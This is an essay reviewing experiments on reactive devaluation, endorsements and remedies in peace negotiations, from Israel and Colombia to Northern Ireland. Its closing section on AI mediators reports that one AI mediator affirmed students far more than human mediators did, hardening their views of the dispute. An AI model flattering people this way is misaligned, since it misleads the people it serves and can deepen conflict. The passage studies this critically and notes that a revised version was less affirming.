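The way a settlement is presented can matter even after both sides have agreed to it. Assouline and Trager (2021), in *Concessions for Concession's Sake*, surveyed representative samples of Jewish Israelis and of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. They kept the terms of a settlement the same and varied whether it looked like a negotiating defeat for one side. The appearance of defeat strongly affected approval, but only under certain conditions.

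Malhotra and Ginges found a case in which the adversary's approval did not reduce support for a peace proposal. In spring 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a two-state agreement negotiated by unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations. They asked people to imagine that polls showed most Israelis supported the accords, that polls showed most opposed them, or that no information was available. They did the same for Palestinian opinion, which produced nine combinations.

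When most Israelis were said to support the accords, 57% of respondents said they would vote for them, compared with 39% when most Israelis were said to oppose them. Palestinian opinion had no effect by itself, but 55% would vote for the accords when the two publics' views matched, compared with 46% when they didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. Respondents also thought that an agreement with similar support on both sides was more likely to be carried out, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in votes. Even when majorities on both sides were said to oppose the accords, 52% would vote for them. Hawks and doves showed the same pattern.

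This is compatible with the results on accepted concessions. When one side makes a concession, the other side's approval mainly shows that the other side gains from it. An agreement differs because both sides have to carry it out.

Respondents only half believed the study's imaginary polls, which could hide a real effect of Palestinian approval. On a seven-point scale, people told that most Palestinians supported the accords had an average agreement of 3.5 with that statement, compared with 3.0 among those told that most opposed them. The "balanced" group also included people who had been told nothing about either public's views. Because the interviewers described few of the accords' terms and both sides had written them, the study can't show that good terms win support for an adversary's proposal. It does show that people can care about whether an agreement will hold as well as about who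 gains from it.

### Endorsements from an armed enemy

Colombia provides a test outside the Middle East. The left-wing Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) fought the state for more than fifty years before the two sides negotiated a peace agreement. Voters narrowly rejected it in a plebiscite in October 2016, and Congress approved a revised version later that year.

Matanock and Garbiras Díaz, in *Could Colombia's Peace Process Still Be Derailed?*, report an experiment from a 2015 survey of 1,390 people in the municipalities most affected by the war. The experiment measured support for a proposal to give the respondents' own areas more seats in the lower house of Congress. Support was 44.4% when the proposal was described as part of the peace process, and 31% when respondents were also told that the FARC endorsed it.

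The drop is large, but it doesn't prove that people were acting against their own interests. Matanock and García-Sánchez (2017) point out in *The Colombian Paradox* that the new seats might represent the FARC's constituencies as well as reduce local grievances. A resident could reasonably take the endorsement as a sign that the rebels expected to benefit. Oddly, mentioning the FARC's support changed people's answers even though an agreement with the FARC required its consent. Many had apparently not made that connection themselves.

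*Considering concessions*, the full account of the experiment, suggests that the devaluation probably contributed to the plebiscite's failure. Matanock and García-Sánchez give more weight to the split between President Juan Manuel Santos, who negotiated the agreement, and his predecessor Álvaro Uribe, who campaigned against it. Support for a negotiated settlement was well above 60% before the two men fell out in 2011, then dropped to between 55% and 58%. The negotiators had not yet announced any terms, so voters can't have been reacting to specific concessions, although other events may have influenced them.

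*Elite Political Cues and Attitude Formation in Post-Conflict Contexts* (Garbiras-Díaz, García-Sánchez and Matanock, 2020) reports a second experiment, from late 2017, that tested the two leaders' influence directly. The researchers surveyed 1,391 people in conflict areas about two provisions. Santos supported a special court for war crimes, and Uribe supported a revised plan that would let established parties compete for the extra seats in Congress. The researchers randomly varied whether respondents learned of each endorsement and measured support for the provisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

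Uribe's endorsement raised support by 0.91 points among people who liked him and made almost no difference among those who didn't. Santos's endorsement lowered support by 0.27 points among people who didn't like him, but this effect was of borderline statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Among people who liked Santos, support rose by only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence that Colombians devalued a plan because a domestic opponent endorsed it is therefore weaker than the Israeli evidence on hawks. Neither extra information about the provisions nor an endorsement from professors, whom most respondents regarded favourably, made a detectable difference.

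In South Sudan, Haas and Khadka (2019), in *If They Endorse It, I Can't Trust It*, found effects several times the size of the one Grant and colleagues found in Israel. They questioned nearly 1,000 people in early 2016, during a lull in the civil war between President Salva Kiir's side, associated with the Dinka, and Riek Machar's, associated with the Nuer. Respondents heard about six policies for a settlement, including power sharing, a truth commission and changes to the national bank. Some heard no endorsement, and others heard that one of the two sides supported the policies. Machar's endorsement lowered Dinka support by 1.21 standard deviations, and Kiir's lowered Nuer support by 1.89.

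The interviews may have exaggerated how much people devalued policies backed by an enemy leader. Where possible, interviewers had the same ethnicity as the people they questioned. Agreeing with an enemy leader in front of a member of one's own group takes some courage during a war, so people might have rejected policies aloud that they privately valued.

Haas and Khadka also surveyed two smaller ethnic groups. The Shilluk, whom Kiir's allies had recently attacked, were much less supportive of policies his side endorsed, but not of those Machar's side endorsed, although the sample had only 59 Shilluk. The 330 Luo, who had suffered violence from both sides, reacted to neither endorsement. Haas and Khadka conclude that fear of being exploited by one side matters more than general hatred of an out-group, since hatred should have turned the Luo against policies endorsed by either side. The result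 also makes sense if people treat endorsements as evidence, because someone who distrusts two rivals equally learns little from one rival's support about whether a plan is good for her.

### What a friendly name can add

Dinka and Nuer respondents in South Sudan did not support the policies more when their own leaders endorsed them. Reagan's name had also added little support in the disarmament survey, but most respondents there already liked the plan. Haas and Khadka found that in South Sudan, support still had room to rise.

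Ukraine provides a harder test because the terms were so unpopular. In Good Authority's *Ukrainians don't think much of Putin's 'peace' plan* (2025), the political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Graeme Robertson describe a face-to-face survey of 1,342 Ukrainians in June and July 2025. About a third would accept giving up the land Russia had controlled before its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and 15.5% would give up land it had taken since. Before answering, a randomly chosen group read a real statement by President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that put saving lives ahead of keeping territory. The statement made virtually no difference to their answers. An online experiment in 2022, when Zelenskyy was very popular, had produced similar results.

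Social pressure doesn't seem to explain the opposition. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Adding a sensitive statement to some people's lists lets researchers estimate how many people agree with it without learning who does. By this method, 18% would accept giving up the land taken since 2022, close to the figure from the direct question.

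Pop-Eleches and Robertson infer that Zelenskyy could not persuade Ukrainians to accept a land-for-peace deal. The experiment does not fully support that inference, because a short statement is much weaker than a president's sustained campaign for a signed agreement with security guarantees. The experiment also did not test reactive devaluation, which would require attributing the same terms to Putin and to someone else. It shows only that a trusted source may fail to win support for terms that people already understand and strongly dislike.

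Uribe's success with his followers suggests that a leader's endorsement can help when supporters know little about a proposal and don't expect the leader to back it. Few Colombians knew the details of the provision he endorsed, and Garbiras-Díaz and colleagues suggest that his support for any part of the peace agreement came as a surprise. Ukrainians, by contrast, had been thinking about the loss of their territory for years.

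An outside power may also be a better messenger than an adversary. *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* (Maoz, 1999) found that Israeli Jews responded more favourably to an appeal for Israeli concessions from an American source than from a Palestinian one. The size of the difference depended on whether they were hawks or doves. The United States was Israel's ally, however, so this is little evidence of how Palestinians would react to the same messenger.

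### From the public to the negotiators

The people in these experiments judged a short text or a few policies once, and their answers had no direct consequences. A negotiator has usually seen earlier drafts, knows the people across the table and can ask them what a vague clause means, which could reduce devaluation by clearing up misunderstandings. But negotiators may also have years of grievances against their counterparts, and in the study of the Beirut news coverage, partisans who thought they knew more saw more bias. Survey experiments on the public can't show which effect is stronger. A negotiator's role may matter too, since participants in only one of the two roles in the student loan experiment devalued the other side's proposals.

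These surveys attribute a whole plan to a single author, which may not correspond to much that happens late in a negotiation. By then a draft often contains clauses from both sides and compromises that neither would have written alone, so it may have no single author. Negotiators can still devalue the latest amendment because of who suggested it.

The surveys are better evidence about whether the public will accept an agreement, which can constrain negotiators. Haas and Khadka give the example of a 2010 Israeli law requiring a referendum on any peace deal that ceded territory. Many observers saw it as an attempt to block such deals, because most surveys showed majorities against them. Leaders can also use unfavorable polls as leverage by telling the other side that voters would never accept its terms. A delegation might reject an offer it privately values because it expects the public to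 devalue it.

But politicians don't always know what the public thinks. Williamson's *What do politicians know about citizens' preferences for peace agreement provisions?* describes a 2019 survey of 250 of Colombia's 267 national legislators. They guessed that 38% of Colombians supported the extra seats for conflict areas, when the true figure was just over 54%. Legislators from parties opposed to the peace agreement tended to underestimate support the most. Telling legislators the real level of support did not, on average, meaningfully change their own positions. Legislators deciding whether to implement a signed agreement are in a different position from negotiators deciding whether to sign one, but the survey is a reason not to assume that a 13-point fall in public support would shift negotiators' support by a similar amount.

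## What peace work taught the Stanford centre, and which remedies have been tested

Lee Ross and his colleagues spent years working with people much closer to real negotiations than survey respondents are. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Wilson, the legal scholar Robert Mnookin, and the psychologists Ross and Amos Tversky founded SCICN in 1984 as the Stanford Center on Conflict and Negotiation. After the centre's 1995 book on barriers, its members began accepting invitations to help with the conflicts between unionists and nationalists in Northern Ireland and between Israelis and Palestinians. They took part in second-track diplomacy, unofficial talks among influential people who don't negotiate for a government. Bland and Ross also describe work with community leaders, peace activists and former prisoners who had given up violence for politics. They found the former prisoners especially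 enlightening.

### Why dialogue disappoints

People in the dialogues that Bland and Ross observed hoped in vain to enlighten each other, and they also misjudged each other's concessions. Each side felt its own losses keenly and thought the other was giving up little that was rightfully its own. The other side's complaints about the terms sounded like a bargaining tactic. Each thought it was the other's turn to move, so both waited, and each took the other's waiting as a sign of insincerity.

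Both sides can sincerely believe they gave up more than they received. Suppose each gives up something worth 10 to itself but only 4 to the other, and peace is worth 20 to each. Each gains 20 + 4 − 10 = 14 from the deal. But a side that looks only at the concessions sees that it gave up 10 and received 4, and thinks the other still owes it 6. Pointing out the gain of 14 doesn't settle the complaint, because the complaint is about fairness.

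Ross thought that ordinary discussion could push groups further apart. In a lecture reported in The Daily Gazette's *Lee Ross's Lecture on Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (2008), he suggested that each participant name one point in the other side's case that has some legitimacy. The student newspaper reports that everyone who used this method in one study reached agreement, but it gives no number of participants and no comparison, so the result is weak evidence.

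### Relational barriers and the four questions

The centre's early analysis mostly treated the parties to a dispute as rivals who had failed to find a trade that would help both. In the field, Bland and Ross met people who saw each other as enemies and felt threatened even when the other side pursued a legitimate interest. They used the term "relational barriers" for this enmity and for the humiliation that can make a weaker party refuse even a good offer, and attributed both to psychological, strategic and structural causes acting together. Ross returned to the problem of unequal power in *Barriers to Agreement in the Asymmetric Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* (2014).

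Relational barriers help to explain why a better offer may fail. People who reject a plan because accepting it would confirm their inferior position may still reject it if it offers more money or land. But the category is so broad that it could cover almost any failed negotiation between enemies, so it is harder to test than reactive devaluation.

Bland and Ross put four questions to people who wanted a dialogue. The first was whether each side could describe a future for the other side that it would find bearable. The two sides don't have to want the same future. Israeli supporters of peace often told Bland and Ross they wanted a "Palestinian Mandela", apparently meaning a popular leader who would concede more than any other. Bland and Ross replied that Nelson Mandela had made no such concessions to white South Africans. He refused any plan that kept the apartheid power structure, but he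 spoke constantly about the place white people would have under majority rule, which made them willing to make concessions they had said they never would.

Another question was why either side should trust the other's promises this time. Both remember broken commitments, so they need to hear what has changed. Bland and Ross think many ceasefires collapse because each side signs expecting events to go its way, and feels free to return to violence when they don't. Their best example of a leader who changed an enemy's mind is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who addressed the Israeli parliament in 1977. He made few if any concessions in his speech, but Israelis took the journey itself as evidence that they could make peace with him.

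The remaining questions concern loss and justice. Bland and Ross found that when dialogue participants described the hopes they had abandoned, their opponents came to see those sacrifices as real. In the example above, each side learns that the concession it values at 4 was worth 10 to the side that made it. On justice, Bland and Ross suggest starting with the worst injustices people currently suffer, then asking whether an imperfectly just peace is better than more fighting. They advise against trying to satisfy both sides' claims, since the conflict exists largely because those claims are incompatible. They adopt a limit from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who would consider any terms except those that treat one of the parties as less than human.

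### Speaking to two audiences in Northern Ireland

Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness led Sinn Féin, the republican party associated with the Irish Republican Army. They had to convince the British government and unionists that their turn to peaceful politics was fundamental, and convince republicans that they hadn't betrayed the cause. They pledged to enter a government and an assembly they had previously refused to join, and told their followers that this was a shrewd step toward the movement's ultimate goals.

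David Ervine, Billy Mitchell and other loyalist leaders did much the same on the Protestant side. They signalled that they would govern with their former enemies and let those enemies pursue their aims through elections. They told their own followers that engaging republicans in politics was the best way to thwart republican extremism and end sectarian violence.

These messages somewhat contradicted each other, and each audience could hear what the leaders told the other. Bland and Ross credit the leaders' success to "reciprocal unilateral action". Each side took steps it could take alone, which improved its own supporters' lives but also showed the other side a future it could bear. Such a step may be harder to devalue than an offer. The opponent doesn't have to accept anything, and the benefit to the side taking the step explains its motive, so there is less reason to suspect a trap.

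### A short plan and a long one

Two unofficial peace plans circulated during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. One, the Geneva Accords, was 39 pages long and had nearly 10,000 words. The other, by the Palestinian academic Sari Nusseibeh and the former Israeli security chief Ami Ayalon, had 465 words and fitted on one page. Under it, Israel would give up nearly all the land it conquered in 1967, apart from agreed swaps, and accept a Palestinian state with its capital in East Jerusalem. Palestinians would give up any collective right of return to Israel, their state would have no army, and neither side would make further claims.

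The plans differed greatly in how easily an ordinary reader could see what each side would lose. The Geneva Accords spent more than 2,000 words on Palestinian refugees and listed five options for them, three of which depended on the discretion of Israel or other countries. A Palestinian could read this as preserving a right of return, and an Israeli as ending one. Bland and Ross report that nearly all the activists and dialogue participants they worked with welcomed the short plan's greater openness about losses, because it left the other side no "wiggle room" to take its gains without accepting its losses.

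The short plan was clear about sacrifices but not about how to carry them out. Bland and Ross acknowledge that moderates on both sides accept East Jerusalem as the Palestinian capital but disagree widely about how West Bank Palestinians would reach the Haram al-Sharif, the mosque compound in the Old City, without making Israelis less safe. Negotiators would still have to write the clauses that the short plan omitted. Stating losses so plainly is also risky, because loss aversion may make people recoil from them. Bland and Ross are betting that the trust people gain from seeing the other side's sacrifices will outweigh this. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a long or short version of the same terms, but nobody assigned the two plans that way, and neither plan got far politically.

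Without a comparison group, testimony of this kind can't show how much a method helps. The participants had chosen to meet the other side, so their preference may not be typical of the public. In Northern Ireland, a military stalemate and pressure from London, Dublin and Washington also pushed the parties toward a settlement, so no one can tell how much the leaders' messages added. But a single case can show that something is possible, such as reassuring opponents and followers at the same time. Field work can also reveal obstacles that researchers hadn't thought to test, such as humiliation, which a student playing a role is unlikely to feel.

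### Changing how an offer is made

A negotiator can ask for the other side's priorities before offering anything. A side that has just said it cares more about prisoners than about roads will find it harder to dismiss an offer to release prisoners as trivial. This mainly targets reinterpretation and shifting preferences. But a side that reveals what it wants most may have to concede more to get it, and may therefore misstate its priorities. A mediator who hears both sides in private can reduce that risk. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the student loan experiment, rating proposals beforehand affected the negotiation, but participants gave those ratings on a researcher's form, which is much safer than telling an adversary what one wants.

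Another remedy is to offer a menu of concessions and let the recipient choose. In the Stanford divestment dispute, the university could have let students pick between the two plans. Neither plan would then have gained appeal from being withheld, and students couldn't have inferred which one the university minded less. But the offering side must be willing to grant anything on the menu, and the recipient may take one item and then ask for the others.

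Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*, came closest to testing this. In six experiments, they compared a choice of first offers with a single package and found that the choice improved both economic results and relations between the negotiators. This supports the menu as a bargaining method, but the menu could work without reducing devaluation, because a negotiator who presents three packages also reveals which trades are possible and so helps the other side find a good one.

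People who receive a concession tend to wonder why the other side is making it, and why now. If the other side doesn't explain, a suspicious recipient will supply an explanation. In *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008) tested one possible explanation, that the recipient's own arguments had prompted the offer.

They recruited 39 students who strongly supported legalising marijuana. Each discussed the subject for five minutes with a confederate posing as an opponent of legalisation, then rated ten possible compromises. The confederate then offered a compromise that the student had just rated "somewhat attractive". She told some students that she had changed her proposal in response to what they had said, and others that she had prepared it beforehand. In the first group, 12 of 19 students (63%) accepted, compared with 8 of 20 (40%) in the second.

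The result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Students in the first group happened to support legalisation more strongly, and the difference in acceptance was highly significant only after the researchers adjusted for this. Without the adjustment, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time. A local polling firm would supposedly use the students' views only if the pair agreed, but refusing was not necessarily a mistake, because students who refused could make a counterproposal.

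The explanation did not make students rate the proposal as more attractive. Ward and colleagues conclude that it instead lowered their threshold for accepting. Students who heard it also liked the confederate more, but they gave that rating after deciding, so they may have liked her because they had accepted her offer. By contrast, the self-affirmation exercise in the 2011 role-plays weakened reactive devaluation itself.

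The confederate's explanation was a lie. A real negotiator who invents an explanation risks losing trust if the other side finds out. Even when it is true, telling opponents that their arguments worked may encourage them to press harder, and the negotiator's own hard-liners may hear it as an admission of giving in.

Deadlines address other problems. They limit how long a recipient's aspirations can rise, and give a leader a reason to tell followers that waiting would have brought nothing better. Reactance may also make an offer more attractive when it is about to expire. But a recipient who already feels humiliated may see a deadline as an ultimatum, and a side that extends its deadline teaches the other to ignore the next one. George Mitchell, the American who chaired the Northern Ireland talks, set a deadline of 9 April 1998. The parties, who had been negotiating for nearly two years, reached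 the Good Friday Agreement the next day. The timing suggests that the deadline helped, but it is not evidence that the parties valued each other's proposals more.

A third party can write the proposal, so that neither side receives it from its adversary. Respondents to the 1986 disarmament survey reacted well to a proposal credited to neutral analysts, but partisans often think that neutral people are against them, as the research on news coverage of Beirut found. Bland and Ross observed the same distrust of outsiders in political conflicts, and warn that a weaker party may also respond coolly to a trade of concessions proposed by a powerful third party. An outside author is therefore likely to help most where people have no strong views about the dispute and need the least help. The parties also lose some control over the terms. They can regain some of it by commenting on successive drafts,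 but each may then suspect the other of having written the parts it dislikes.

### Changing what people expect

In *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts*, Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2014) tested an easy remedy, which is to warn people about naive realism. In three experiments with Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel, some participants read a description of naive realism that didn't mention the conflict, and others read a neutral text. Hawks on both sides who read the description said they were more open to the adversary's narrative, meaning its account of the conflict and its history. The description had no such effect on doves.

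Doves were already less resistant to the other side's narrative, so they had less to change. In the third experiment, hawks were also readier than doves to recognise the bias in themselves after reading about it. Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin offer this as a possible explanation in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* It is surprising because naive realism should make people see the bias mainly in their opponents, and some readers of such a warning probably do. Participants who had just read about closed-mindedness may also have wanted to look open-minded. The experiments did not measure whether participants valued the adversary's proposals more, and saying they were open to its history does not show that they did.

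The largest effects come from two experiments on expecting success. Jarrett (2010) describes the first in *Why it's time for the media to help our politicians believe they can succeed*. In it, 34 undergraduates negotiated with a graduate student, who was secretly working with the researchers, over how to divide university funds. Half were told only to try their best to reach agreement, while the other half were also told that every previous pair had succeeded. The graduate student made everyone the same offers. All 17 students who expected success accepted her final offer, compared with 5 of the other 17.

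In the second experiment, Jewish Israeli business students negotiated with an Arab confederate over how to divide funds between Israelis and Palestinians. When told that virtually all earlier negotiations had ended in agreement, 31 of 38 students accepted the final offer, compared with 13 of 38 in the control group. Liberman, Anderson and Ross (2010), in *Achieving difficult agreements*, attribute the effect partly to how the students behaved and partly to how they interpreted the other side's offers. Students who expected success made more generous counteroffers, which left a smaller gap between their own proposal and the final offer. They also tended to see the other side's offers as attempts to reach agreement rather than to gain an advantage.

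In the first experiment, students who expected success also rated the confederate's offers as fairer. These ratings come closer to testing reactive devaluation than a count of acceptances does, because they suggest that expectations can change how people judge identical offers. But the researchers didn't measure how students rated the same terms when someone else offered them, or before anyone had, so they can't say whether devaluation fell. Students may also have been reluctant to become the first pair to fail, or may have taken the record of agreement as evidence that the offers were reasonable.

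Parties to a long conflict rarely have a perfect record of success, and a mediator who invented one would be deceiving them. Liberman and colleagues suggest building on earlier agreements about smaller issues, or on mutual expressions of goodwill and commitment. Both are weaker than a perfect record, and people in a bitter conflict may also distrust expressions of goodwill.

### AI mediators

The conflict resolution group Dialogue Action worked with SCICN and Regent's Park College, Oxford, to consult mediators, officials and technology companies about artificial intelligence in mediation. The resulting report, *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), recommends pilot projects, such as a tool that draws on past mediations, but also recommends that people lead the process because peacemaking depends on relationships. Two experiments tested AI systems on everyday disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion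 and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel with an AI buyer. An AI mediator reduced the negative emotion in sellers' messages and suggested more trade-offs than novice human mediators did. Talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) studied private conversations that prepare people for a negotiation, which are one way to ask about priorities first. Among 38 students facing a dispute with imaginary roommates, AI and professional human mediators produced similar gains in trust and confidence. But the AI affirmed what students said about twice as often as the human mediators did, and its students tended to attach more importance to the disputed issues afterwards,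 while the human mediators' students attached less. A mediator that flatters people in private could therefore strengthen their belief that they alone see the dispute clearly. A revised version, tested on 22 more students, was much less affirming. Neither experiment measured reactive devaluation, and the 2025 report tested no remedy. To measure reactive devaluation, researchers would have to show people the same proposal attributed to an AI mediator, a human mediator and the adversary.
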